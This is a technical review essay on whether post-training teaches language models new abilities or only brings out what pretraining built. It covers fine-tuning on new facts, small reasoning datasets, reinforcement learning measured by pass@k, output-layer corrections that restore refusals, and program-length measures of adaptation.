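Learning new facts can make a model less reliable about old ones. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) measured this with PaLM 2-S, a base model from Google, and simple questions about people, places and works. They asked the model each question repeatedly, with different worked examples in the prompt, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never gave the right answer. They then fine-tuned the model on datasets with different shares of unknown facts and tested it on other questions.

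The model learned unknown facts much more slowly than it learned to answer questions whose answers it already knew. When its test accuracy peaked, after 5 to 10 passes through the data, it had learned most of the known examples and few of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown facts did little harm. After 50 passes the model had learned every training example, and its test accuracy had fallen. Gekhman and colleagues fitted a straight-line relationship:

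$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3\,k - 8.3\,u$$

Here $k$ and $u$ are the known and unknown examples the model has learned, as shares of the whole training set. If half the set is unknown, the model scores about 40.6% after learning only the known half and about 36.4% after learning both halves.

The damage extended to facts the base model had known well. After training only on unknown facts, the model answered 95.6% of questions about those well-known facts correctly at its best point, but only 55.8% after 50 passes. Gekhman and colleagues saw their results as support for the view that models get most of their factual knowledge from pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches them to use it. The results fit that view, but they also show that fine-tuning can teach new facts, since the model slowly memorised all of them.

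Two years later, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, found that much of this damage is avoidable. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known and 8,000 unknown facts. The model learned about 95% of the unknown ones, but its accuracy on other facts it already knew fell about 15 points from its peak. There was no such drop when the training data contained only known facts.

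The researchers then added a KL penalty, similar to the one in RLHF, for moving too far from an earlier version of the model. The model still learned nearly as many new facts, and the loss shrank to about 2 points. Fine-tuning can therefore teach facts fairly reliably, at least when the test repeats the training questions, but the usual method, without the penalty, causes a larger loss.

Kaplan and colleagues attribute the loss to interference between similar names. They taught the model that invented places were in real countries. When 10,000 of the places had names assembled from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", the model's score on real places fell by 10.3 points. It fell by 2.1 points when the names were random codes instead. With a million facts, the drop was 39 points for the name-like places and at most 4 for the codes. In their explanation, learning that Bergadena is in Greece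 also pushes the answer for Milan towards Greece, because the model represents the two names similarly. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites a related finding that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts.

They also tuned the same model on 15,000 of Alpaca's instruction examples, changing only the weights in its attention layers, which combine information from different positions in the text. In the earlier experiment, this restriction had kept the model from learning almost any new facts. On Alpaca, the restricted tuning still raised the share of answers that a judge preferred from 38.8% to 47.2%. Normal tuning raised it to 50.5%. Most of the model's improvement as an assistant therefore seems not to have required new facts.

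Even ordinary instruction data contains facts that are new to the model. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) split the answers in a human-written dataset into single claims and checked whether Qwen3-4B could recall each one before tuning. The model could recall about 79% of the claims that required knowledge. The remaining fifth were new to it, or at least not firmly learned.

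Becker and colleagues then varied the share of known claims in the training answers and kept the prompts and the number of refusals the same. When all the claims were known, evidence supported 51.8% of what the tuned model wrote in short biographies. When half or none were known, the figure was about 39%. However, the model trained only on known claims declined to write 214 of the 500 biographies, compared with 13 and 4 for the other two, and produced fewer correct claims overall.

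## Reasoning models: small datasets and reinforcement learning

In early 2025, two groups reported that about a thousand training examples were enough to turn a chat model into a strong reasoning model, which works through a problem at length and checks its steps before answering. Both groups concluded that the chat model already had the ability to reason. The small number of examples contrasts with the findings of Raghavendra and colleagues, who saw scores on school maths, which is easier, keep rising well past a thousand examples.

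### Competition maths from a thousand examples

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, fine-tuned Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 817 maths problems with long worked solutions. Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *s1*, fine-tuned the same model on 1,000 questions, mostly from maths and science. Their hardest maths test was AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American competition for strong secondary-school students, all with whole-number answers from 0 to 999.

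| | LIMO | s1 |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples | 817 | 1,000 |
| AIME 2024, before and after | 16.5%, 57.1% | 26.7%, 50.0% |
| MATH500 (competition maths) | 79.4%, 94.8% | 84.0%, 92.6% |
| GPQA (advanced science) | 48.0%, 66.7% | 49.0%, 56.6% |

The model is the same, but its starting scores on AIME differ by ten points, probably because of the test settings. Ye and colleagues averaged 16 randomly sampled attempts at each problem, while Muennighoff and colleagues used greedy decoding. With 30 problems and one attempt at each, the s1 training raised the number of correct answers from eight to 15.

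Both groups looked for difficult problems. Ye and colleagues started with tens of millions and dropped those that a small maths model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems that strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek R1 often got wrong. The solutions came from official answer keys, human experts and several models, including R1. The researchers preferred solutions with detailed explanations of the hard steps and frequent checks of intermediate results.

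Muennighoff and colleagues collected 59,029 questions and had one of Google's Gemini reasoning models write a solution to each. They removed badly formatted questions and any that either of two Qwen2.5 models could answer, then sampled 1,000 from 50 subject areas, favouring questions with long solutions. A model trained on a random 1,000 from the same pool scored only 36.7% on AIME. Training on all 59,000 gave 53.3%, one problem more than training on the chosen 1,000. The 95% confidence interval for that difference runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better, which is too wide to establish a plateau.

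The abstract of "LIMO: Less is More for Reasoning" reports a rise from 6.5% to 57.1% on AIME. The 6.5% is the score of a version tuned on 100,000 examples from another dataset, NuminaMath, and that tuning made the model worse. The paper's claim of a 40.5-point improvement across ten benchmarks uses the same comparison. The average gain over the starting model was 22.9 points, which is still large for 817 examples. Another version, tuned on 114,000 solutions from R1, scored 50.2% on AIME.

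An automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the s1 training solutions correct. Muennighoff and colleagues kept the wrong ones because they wanted to teach the process of reasoning. The model still improved a lot, but it probably didn't learn much mathematics from solutions that were wrong almost half the time. Muennighoff and colleagues compare their result to the superficial alignment hypothesis and suggest that the training "just activates" an ability from pretraining. But checking a result and trying another approach affect which problems the model gets right, so they are more than a format in LIMA's sense.

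More data may still help. DeepSeek tuned a model of the same size as s1 on 800,000 solutions, and it scored 72.6% on AIME, 22.6 points higher than s1. The solutions came from a different teacher than s1's, so the amount of data may not be the only reason for the higher score.

Muennighoff and colleagues also improved the model's accuracy without further training. When the model was about to stop reasoning, the software replaced the stop marker with the word "Wait", which often led the model to recheck its work. This raised AIME accuracy from 50.0% to 56.7%, or two more problems. They presented this as a way to improve answers by spending more computation on each one. Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, attributes most of the measured relationship between reasoning length and accuracy to cutting the reasoning short, which lowers the score.

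### What the starting model had already learned

LIMO and s1 both started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, which Alibaba had already post-trained, rather than from a base model. Their results therefore show how little *further* training the model needed, and the total post-training behind them used far more than a thousand examples.

The model's pretraining data also included a great deal of mathematics. In Ye and colleagues' version of the hypothesis, a few examples suffice if the model already has the relevant knowledge from pretraining and enough room to reason at length. They note that Llama 3's pretraining data included 3.7 trillion tokens for mathematical reasoning, more than all of Llama 2's pretraining data.

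To test this condition, Ye and colleagues trained the older Qwen1.5-32B-Chat on the same 817 examples. It has the same architecture and number of weights as the Qwen2.5 model, but reached only 10.0% on AIME and 60.4% on MATH500. They attribute the difference to the better maths and code data in Qwen2.5's pretraining. The result supports the idea that pretraining matters most, and means that a thousand examples are enough only for some models. But the two starting models also differ in their post-training, so the experiment cannot show which stage made the difference.

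Another complication is that many of the solutions came from stronger reasoning models. Training one model on another's output is called distillation. As with LIMA, whether such examples taught the model anything new depends on what it could do before tuning. Muennighoff and colleagues had the starting model answer each question up to 64 times and took the most common answer, but this was still less accurate than s1. However, this method misses correct answers that the model gives only occasionally.

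### Counting success in many attempts

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts at a problem is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1 - p)^k.$$

A model with a 5% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 40% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts and a 99.4% chance in a hundred. For a whole benchmark, researchers average pass@k over the problems.

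Further training can raise a model's success rate on a single attempt while lowering its chance of solving a problem at least once in many attempts. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance per attempt of solving each of two problems. After further training, it has a 90% chance on the first and no chance on the second. Its average pass@1 has risen from 5% to 45%, but its average pass@100 has fallen from 99% to 50%.

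This could happen in reinforcement learning on checkable problems. In a common method, GRPO, the model writes a group of answers to one problem and a program gives each a reward $r_i$, 1 if it is correct and 0 if not. Training then makes each answer more or less likely according to its advantage:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

If only one of eight answers is correct, it gets an advantage of about 2.6 and each of the others gets about −0.4. If all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore requires a model that sometimes answers correctly.

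### Base models that catch up

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared models before and after reinforcement learning using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. For maths, they tested Qwen2.5 base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and Llama-3.1-8B, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems with one attempt, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of attempts and then overtook them. On one benchmark, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about nine percentage points at 128 attempts. Results were similar for coding and visual problems, although the starting models in those tests were already instruction-tuned.

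They also followed Qwen2.5-7B as they trained it with GRPO on 2,000 olympiad-style maths problems:

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

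Most of the gain on new problems came in the first 150 steps, when pass@256 barely changed. After that, the model improved mainly on its training problems, and the range of new problems it could solve narrowed. Three of the six reinforcement learning methods compared in the paper matched or slightly exceeded the base model's 69.1% on new problems. The narrowing therefore depends on the method and the length of training, and the paper's claim that base models "consistently" win is too strong.

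Part of the early gain may be due to format. Yue and colleagues gave the base models no worked examples and report that the models often produced badly formatted or nonsensical answers. Judging by URIAL's results, a better prompt might have raised the models' pass@1 considerably.

The starting and trained models also solved mostly the same problems. On AIME 2024, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once, and the trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a section of a coding benchmark, the starting model solved 23 problems and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model had not solved.

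In maths, pass@k can count lucky guesses as successes. A program that picked AIME answers at random would have a 64% chance of getting the right one in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore removed the problems that seemed easy to guess and read the reasoning on the hardest ones left. The base model had reached the correct answer on seven of these, and five of the six clear cases had at least one valid solution. This is reassuring, but the sample is very small.

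One of the two base-model solutions they print as correct also contains two errors that cancel out. The problem asks how many residents of a town own all four of certain items. The model sets up a valid equation but writes 1,924 for a sum that should be 2,024 and 805 for one that should be 905. Both sums are 100 too low, so their difference is still correct and the model gets the right answer, 73. Its method was clearly workable, but checking only the final answer would not distinguish this solution from one without errors.

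Yue and colleagues conclude that current reinforcement learning makes correct answers more likely without adding new reasoning. If so, it elicits abilities the base model already has, as the superficial alignment hypothesis would predict. But a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 by training on its solutions did better than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. By their measure, post-training can extend what a model can do, which counts against the hypothesis. DeepSeek's distilled models had far more training data than LIMO or s1, however, so this does not settle whether a thousand examples can do the same.

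### Swapping only the tokens that changed

Token-by-token comparisons show how reinforcement learning raises accuracy. *Sparse but Critical*, by a team at Alibaba, compared Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained using the SimpleRL and DAPO recipes. DAPO omits the KL penalty and allows larger increases in the probability of unlikely tokens. The team compared the models' next-token distributions using Jensen-Shannon divergence, a symmetric relative of KL divergence, on contexts taken from the trained models' own answers. The trained and base models' distributions were almost identical at more than 98% of positions for SimpleRL and more than 83% for DAPO. Supervised fine-tuning of the same base model changed many more positions.

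The changes were largest on average at the start of an answer and rose slightly near the end, but individual answers had large changes throughout. Common words, reasoning terms and pieces of equations were frequent at the changed positions, while digits and operators were frequent at the unchanged ones. However, a word was a poor predictor of whether its position had changed. For example, "the" was among the most frequent words at changed positions, but most of its occurrences were at positions that had hardly changed.

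Even at positions that training changed strongly, the trained model's first choice was among the base model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. The base model gave a probability below 1% to only about 5% of DAPO's first choices at these positions, and to almost none of SimpleRL's. DAPO was also the more accurate model, and the researchers suggest that its rare promotion of such unlikely choices may matter.

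They then tested whether the changed tokens were responsible for the gains. The base model wrote an answer, but wherever the two models' distributions differed by more than a set threshold, the software took the next token from the trained model. In the reverse test, the trained model wrote the answer and the base model supplied the tokens at those positions. The token counts exclude swaps that left the token unchanged.

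| Main model on AIME 2024 | Tokens taken from | Share of tokens | Tokens per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | SimpleRL | 3.9% | 38 | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Base | 5.0% | 29 | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Base | DAPO | 7.8% | 280 | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Base | 10.1% | 173 | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

Swapping a small share of tokens was enough to create or remove the entire gain from reinforcement learning. On AIME 2025, using 13 tokens per answer from SimpleRL raised the base model's accuracy from 5.3% to over 14%, slightly more than SimpleRL scored alone. Accuracy changed gradually with the number of swaps, so the effect was not limited to the opening of the answer. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable with the ones they replaced but still led to different solutions.

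The result fits the second sense of "superficial", that post-training changes few output tokens. It is weaker evidence that the model learned nothing new, because the trained model determined where to intervene and what to write. The base model may also give each of those tokens a fair probability and still rarely produce all of them in one answer.

### Problems that the starting model never solves

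If reinforcement learning only makes existing solutions more likely, it should fail on problems the starting model never solves. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested this in *RL Grokking Recipe* with puzzles based on Manufactoria, an old browser game in which players build factories that sort robots by coloured tape. They wrote new puzzles in their own programming syntax, which no model could have seen in pretraining. In one family of puzzles, the program has to accept tapes that contain a certain sequence of colours.

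Qwen3-4B-Instruct made 128 attempts at each of the 100 test puzzles in this family and solved none. If its chance of success was the same on every puzzle, these 12,800 failures put that chance below about 0.02%. Training with a reward only for complete solutions also failed, as the advantage formula suggests.

Sun and colleagues then rewarded the model for the share of test cases its program passed. Progress soon stopped, but by then the model could produce a complete solution on rare occasions. They switched back to rewarding only complete solutions. The success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose suddenly to nearly 100%.

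This is the clearest case here of post-training teaching a model to do something it previously could not do in any practical sense. A supporter of the hypothesis can reply that the model already knew how to program and only combined familiar steps, but most new skills could be described that way. However, models in the same study that were trained to write programs simulating bouncing balls handled harder versions and some new combinations of those tasks, but mostly failed when a problem needed a different kind of solution. *OMEGA* (2025) similarly found that reinforcement learning improved the maths skills it trained, while accuracy on problems that required a new strategy stayed near zero.

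Longer training is another possible answer to Yue and colleagues, who trained for only 450 steps. Sun and colleagues cite ProRL, which used prolonged reinforcement learning and reported progress on puzzles where the base model did poorly. But longer training can also do harm, as the table of training steps showed.

*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) separates gains from losses by tracking whether Qwen2.5-Math-7B could solve individual problems within 256 attempts as training progressed. Some problems became solvable, but others stopped being solvable and increasingly offset the gains. The average can therefore fall even when there are real gains on some problems. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight attempts raised pass@256 above the base model's level on difficult benchmarks. However, the model may already have been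 able to solve some of these problems, since a model with a 5% chance of success per attempt fails eight times in a row about two-thirds of the time.

Several studies examine whether reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained a model on a game in which it had to reach a target by doing arithmetic on given numbers. After training, it could handle more numbers than it had practised with and build expressions of new shapes. *Select and Improve* (2026) used chains of small algebra problems in which each result was needed for the next step. Reinforcement learning extended the models' skill from chains of two problems to chains of three to five if earlier supervised training had included some chains of two. Without those examples, the models did not improve, although they could solve the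 separate problems.

Whether reinforcement learning expands what a model can solve may also depend on the type of task. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai (2026) studied agents that use tools over several rounds, varying the number of attempts and the number of rounds. On tasks that required combining steps, the trained agent's lead over the base model grew with more attempts, the opposite of what Yue and colleagues found in maths. Supervised training on matched data reduced what the agent could solve, so Zhai attributes the gain to the agent's own exploration rather than the data. An agent's early action determines what it sees next, which may be why the base model did not catch up when given more attempts.

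### Rare successes and new abilities

The dispute continued into mid-2026, partly over what counts as an ability. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) argues that ordinary reinforcement learning, without outside help in exploring, can only "exploit, preserve, or collapse" what the base model's distribution contains. This claim is compatible with some problems becoming solvable within 256 attempts after training, because training may only have raised a very small probability of success. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt has a 77% chance of failing all 256.

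In this strict sense, however, almost nothing could count as new, because a language model gives nearly every sequence of tokens some probability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random tokens would eventually spell out a correct solution. They consider up to 1,024 attempts realistic. That limit is reasonable, but a different one would change which problems count as within the model's abilities.

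If an ability means succeeding within a certain number of attempts, training that raises a model's chance of success from 5% to 90% is elicitation. Lake and colleagues' standard is that a prompt can "consistently" bring out the behaviour. Under that standard, the same change would be a new ability unless a better prompt also made the base model reliable. The choice of definition matters less for a programmer who can run a hundred attempts against a complete set of tests until one passes than for someone seeking medical advice, who has no such test and so has little use for one correct answer among a hundred.

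The results of *Ring-Zero* (2026) can support both positions. *Ring-Zero* applied reinforcement learning directly to a base model with a trillion weights. Pass@1024 rose early in training and then levelled off, while pass@1 kept rising. The paper interprets the first phase as an expansion of what the model can do and the second as practice within the new limits. Yet it also describes the new reasoning patterns as "dormant" since pretraining, as a supporter of the superficial alignment hypothesis would. The rise in pass@1024 doesn't show whether the abilities were new, because a problem that the base model solves once in 10,000 attempts would usually count as unsolved at 1,024.

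## Two attempts to measure how much post-training adds

Researchers who dispute whether post-training teaches new abilities often agree on the results but differ over what to call them. Two groups have tried to settle the dispute by measurement. In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) measure how much of an aligned model's behaviour they can reproduce by changing only the last layer of the base model. Vergara-Browne and colleagues measure the length of the shortest program that makes a model good at a task.

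### Changing only the output layer

A language model computes its next-token distribution in two stages. A stack of layers turns the context $x$ into a list of numbers, the hidden state $h = f(x)$. The output layer, a single matrix $W$, then turns the hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

$$\text{scores} = W h = W f(x)$$

A fixed formula converts the scores into probabilities. $f$ contains all the layers that combine information from different positions in the text, so a change to $W$ can only affect how the model chooses a token from what $f$ has computed. Chen and colleagues define superficial knowledge as whatever a change to $W$ can capture, and think of it as restyling the output. They call anything that requires a change to $f$ deep knowledge.

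To extract the superficial part, they leave $f$ in the base model as it is and add a trainable correction $\Delta W$ to the output layer. The corrected base model and the aligned model read the same text, and training makes their next-token distributions as similar as possible:

$$\min_{\Delta W} \sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(P_t^{\text{aligned}} \,\|\, P_t^{\text{base}+\Delta W}\right)$$

The correction learns from the aligned model's own distributions because other training examples might contain knowledge that the aligned model never had.

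The researchers used about 3,100 training questions from GSM8K, Toxigen, AdvBench and TruthfulQA, and tested on other questions from the same datasets. Toxigen tests for toxic statements about groups of people, AdvBench has harmful requests, and TruthfulQA has questions that invite common falsehoods. Each cell in this table gives the scores of the base model, the base model with the corrected output layer, and the aligned model, in that order.

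| Model | GSM8K, correct | AdvBench, answers rated most harmful | TruthfulQA, true and informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.7%, 14.0%, 23.0% | 66%, 0%, 0% | 34%, 66%, 68% |
| Llama-2-13B | 6.6%, 22.6%, 32.4% | 80%, 0%, 0% | 23%, 55%, 71% |
| Mistral-7B v0.3 | 22.4%, 27.7%, 44.0% | 92%, 12%, 6% | 33%, 64%, 75% |
| Qwen, 3 billion weights | 63.8%, 67.0%, 72.3% | 29%, 0%, 0% | 40%, 65%, 74% |

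The corrected output layer reproduced nearly all of the safety gain. On Toxigen, it lowered the toxicity scores of all four models to zero, matching the aligned versions. It recovered less of the gain in maths. The paper's headline figures, 58% of the improvement in maths and 78% of the improvement in truthfulness, cover only the two Llama-2 models. The same calculation gives 25% of the maths improvement for Mistral and 38% for Qwen.

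Chen and colleagues' method also did better than LIMA's thousand examples and URIAL's prompt on almost every test. For Llama-2-7B, training on LIMA's examples raised the share of answers rated most harmful from 66% to 84%. The comparison favours Chen and colleagues' method, though, because only their method used training questions from the four datasets.

### One wrong digit

In one example, correcting the output layer fixed the model's method but not its final addition. A customer buys three dozen donuts at $68 a dozen, two dozen cupcakes at $80 and six dozen cheesecakes at $55. The base model, Llama-2, adds the three prices and answers $203. With the corrected output layer, it opens with "To find the total cost" and correctly calculates the three amounts as $204, $160 and $330, but adds them up to $894. The aligned model writes much the same solution and gets the right total, $694. When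 the base model is given the aligned model's solution up to the total, its top prediction for the first digit is still 8.

In another problem, James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week. The corrected base model again sets out its work neatly, but it leaves out "three times a week" and answers 180 metres instead of 540. Chen and colleagues conclude that the remaining gap is probably in reasoning and taking in the whole context, though they support this with only a few examples.

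They also measured KL divergence by position in 100 answers. The base and aligned models differed most over roughly the first ten tokens, where the corrected output layer removed almost all of the difference. It removed less at later positions.

### Moving the correction to another model

The correction $\Delta W$ works for only one model, since each model has its own hidden states. The researchers therefore trained a second version that takes the base model's highest token scores as input and predicts how alignment would change the scores. They trained it on Llama-2-7B and its chat version, then attached it to the base Llama-2-13B. The larger model's maths score rose from 6.6% to 16.8%, and none of its answers to AdvBench prompts got the worst rating.

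The same add-on repaired a chat model after further fine-tuning had undone its safety training. The share of its answers rated most harmful fell from 96% to 8%, while its score on the exam questions in MMLU dropped by one point. Using URIAL's prompt instead reduced the share only to 93%.

These results suggest that a base model's token scores already contain enough information to tell a harmful request from an ordinary one, at least when the request is as blunt as those in AdvBench. The add-on only has to turn that information into a refusal. But the researchers trained it on requests from the same dataset and did not test it against users who try to get around refusals. They also did not check whether it refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous.

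### Location and novelty

The output layer holds a lot of information, even though it is a small part of the network. Llama-2-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so $W$ has about 131 million weights. People who consider alignment superficial because it takes little training or changes few weights are unlikely to accept a change to 131 million weights as proof.

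The part of the maths gain that Chen and colleagues call deep may include abilities that the base model already had. A prompt with worked solutions changes no weights, but it affects what every layer computes. With such a prompt, Llama-2-13B scores 23.6% on GSM8K, about the same as with the corrected output layer. The prompt and the correction may help with different problems, so combining them might close more of the gap to the chat model's 32.4%.

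Their measurement is more informative about safety. If an output layer can make a base model refuse, the layers below it must already represent most of what the decision requires, so alignment did not have to build that representation. "Restyling" is a poor name for this change, however, because refusing affects whether the user gets the harmful content, not just the style of the response.

### The length of the shortest program

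Vergara-Browne and colleagues (ICML 2026) ask how many bits someone would have to write down to make a model reach a given score. They ignore where in the network the change takes place.

Their definition of a task $T$ includes the possible inputs and outputs, the probability $p$ of each input, and a function $S$ that scores an output. In their running example, the inputs are school maths problems such as "how many fruits are three apples and two oranges?" The output "five" scores 1 and any wrong answer scores 0. A program $P$ that takes a problem and returns an answer has an average score:

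$$\text{score}_T(P) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p}\left[S(x, P(x))\right]$$

The task complexity at performance $\delta$ is the length of the shortest program that scores at least $\delta$:

$$C(T_\delta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P) \geq \delta\}$$

So $C(T_{90\%})$ is the length of the shortest program that solves 90% of the maths problems. The program has to be self-contained, which presumably makes it very long, because it must understand English, plan the steps and do the arithmetic. Now suppose that the program may also use the weights $\theta$ of a language model without counting their length. This gives the conditional task complexity:

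$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_P \{\text{len}(P) : \text{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}$$

Here $P_\theta$ is a program with access to the weights. If the model can already do the maths, the program may need only a line or two of instructions. A model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to a task if $C(T_\delta \mid \theta) \leq b$, meaning some program of at most $b$ bits brings it to the score $\delta$. For example, a model that reaches 90% with a program of 5,000 bits is (5,000 bits, 90%)-adaptable to school maths.

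In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis claims that a pretrained model is $(b, \delta)$-adaptable to many complex tasks of practical interest, with relatively small $b$ and relatively high $\delta$. A task is "complex" if $C(T_\delta)$ is high, meaning that it would require a long program without the model.

The definition builds on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given string. Kolmogorov complexity does not fit machine learning well, because a task can have infinitely many inputs and models are not expected to score perfectly.

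### Prompts, data and adapters as programs

Supporters of the hypothesis had pointed to small training sets, small changes in the weights, and prompts that need no training. Vergara-Browne and colleagues treat each of these as a way to write a short program, so they can compare all three by program length in bits.

A prompt becomes a program made up of a short script and the compressed text of the prompt. The model itself compresses the text by arithmetic coding, which uses about $-\log_2 p$ bits for a token to which the model assigns probability $p$. A token with probability 1/2 takes one bit, and one with probability 1/1000 takes about ten. The program decompresses the prompt, puts it before the question and runs the model.

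Training data works in a similar way. The program contains compressed examples. It decompresses them batch by batch, trains the model on each batch, and then answers the test questions with the trained model. The fine-tuned weights take up no space in the program because it recreates them each time it runs.

A third kind of program contains changes to the weights. LoRA, a common method, leaves a weight matrix $W$ as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices, $W' = W + AB$. If $W$ has 4,096 rows and columns, it contains almost 17 million weights, but the thinnest possible $A$ and $B$ together contain only 8,192 numbers, which take up about 131,000 bits at 16 bits each. A variant of LoRA also learns how many numbers to use and how precisely to store them.

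The number of bits measures only the length of the finished program and excludes the training or other effort used to find it. For instance, the adapters were trained on up to 395,000 maths examples, but none of these examples adds to the length of a program that stores only the adapter.

### A few hundred bytes

The researchers tested three open models: SmolLM3, with 3 billion weights, and Olmo 3 at two sizes, 7 billion and 32 billion. Their main results use versions from before midtraining, which reduces the problem of assistant-like text in base models.

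With an empty prompt, the three models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised Olmo3-32B's score to 72.2%. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised Olmo3-7B from 22.63 to 34.43 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 100 that measures overlap with a human translation.

Most of these bits are probably the code for running the model with a prompt, which takes up 3,704 bits. The shortest successful programs in the paper generally use prompts, and if these two do as well, their prompts account for only 654 and 288 bits, or 82 and 36 bytes. A model can hardly learn arithmetic or French from so little text. The prompts more likely show it what kind of answer to give and when to stop, as the original hypothesis would predict.

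Beyond the shortest lengths, programs that train on a small amount of data did best, and adapters did best at even longer lengths. Accuracy gains shrank quickly as programs grew. Olmo3-32B reached 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of about 1.2 million bits, or 151 kilobytes. This was six points higher than with the 4,358-bit program, but the program was roughly 275 times as long.

### Before and after post-training

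The researchers then compared three versions of Olmo3-7B: one with random weights, one after pretraining and one after post-training. The best GSM8K score they could reach with any program was 1.1% from random weights and 67.6% from the pretrained model. Reaching 67.6% took a program of about 5 million bits, or 625 kilobytes. For the post-trained model, the score barely changed as programs grew beyond 10,000 bits.

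The researchers interpret this as a precise version of the view that post-training brings out what a model learned in pretraining. Pretraining makes a high score achievable, and post-training makes the program that achieves it much shorter. But post-training also raised the best scores. SmolLM3's rose from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on following precise instructions. If post-training had only made existing performance easier to reach, the best scores should have stayed about the same, assuming the researchers found the best programs for the pretrained model.

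The post-training data for both models included material related to the tests. SmolLM3's data, for example, contained artificial questions based on GSM8K's training set and practice with the kinds of rules used in IFEval, the instruction-following test. Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly explain why the post-trained models needed such short programs, since a model already trained on school maths does not need a program to supply examples of it. To separate this effect from the general effect of post-training, the researchers added translation and e-SNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. They plot those results but do not discuss them.

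Each of these lengths is for a single task. Olmo 3's post-training used about 45 billion tokens, or 180 gigabytes of text by the paper's estimate, and prepared the models for many tasks. We can therefore infer little from the 625 kilobytes for school maths about how much post-training added in total. The total could be much smaller than 180 gigabytes, because the data is repetitive and the tasks overlap.

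### The 6.2-gigabyte program

SmolLM3 seems to be the exception. Before post-training, it reached its best GSM8K score only with a program of about 50 billion bits, or 6.2 gigabytes. That is the size of the model itself, which has about 3 billion weights at 16 bits each. The program contained a complete set of new weights to replace the old ones. Taken at face value, this means pretraining did not shorten the program needed for this score.

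But a much shorter program very likely exists. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) explain why with an example in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*. Alice has fine-tuned a model and wants Bob, who has the same starting model, to have the fine-tuned version. She could send him billions of bits of weights. But if they have agreed on the training procedure, she can send him the training data instead, and he can repeat the training to get the same model.

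Vergara-Browne and colleagues estimate that their largest training set, for GSM8K, compresses to about 30 million bits, or under 4 megabytes. A program containing this data and the right training settings should reproduce the result of the 6.2-gigabyte program at less than a thousandth of its length. They may have missed this shorter program because they tried the lowest learning rate, and so the smallest training steps, only for programs that store the whole model.

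They use the same reasoning against BitDelta, a method that compresses the effect of fine-tuning to about one bit per weight. For SmolLM3, that would be 3 billion bits, a hundred times more than the training data. They argue that BitDelta therefore overstates how much information fine-tuning adds, but the same objection applies to their own figure for SmolLM3.

### Replies to the critics

Raghavendra and colleagues objected to the hypothesis because scores kept rising with more training examples. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why the definition includes a target score $\delta$. Reaching 70% on a task may take little information and reaching 95% an enormous amount, and the hypothesis does not imply that the two are equally easy. For Olmo3-32B on GSM8K, even their longest programs scored little higher than 78.4%, so they suggest that further gains may take considerably more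 information.

The reply refutes the claim that a few examples must bring a model to its best possible score. But it does so by making the hypothesis compatible with any rising curve, however steep or long. It doesn't show whether the last 20 points come from new skills.

They argue, against Chen and colleagues, that "superficial" need not mean "readable by a linear layer". When they trained only the output layer of Olmo3-7B for GSM8K, the program was longer and less accurate than their best ones. So even if training the output layer fails, a task may still need little new information, because a short prompt or a small adapter in other layers may succeed.

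This is a good objection to using the output layer as a general test of the hypothesis. It does not affect the safety results, where the output layer succeeded, or the question of which layers alignment has to change. If a model needed only a tiny change deep in the network, the two papers would classify that change differently.

### Upper bounds only

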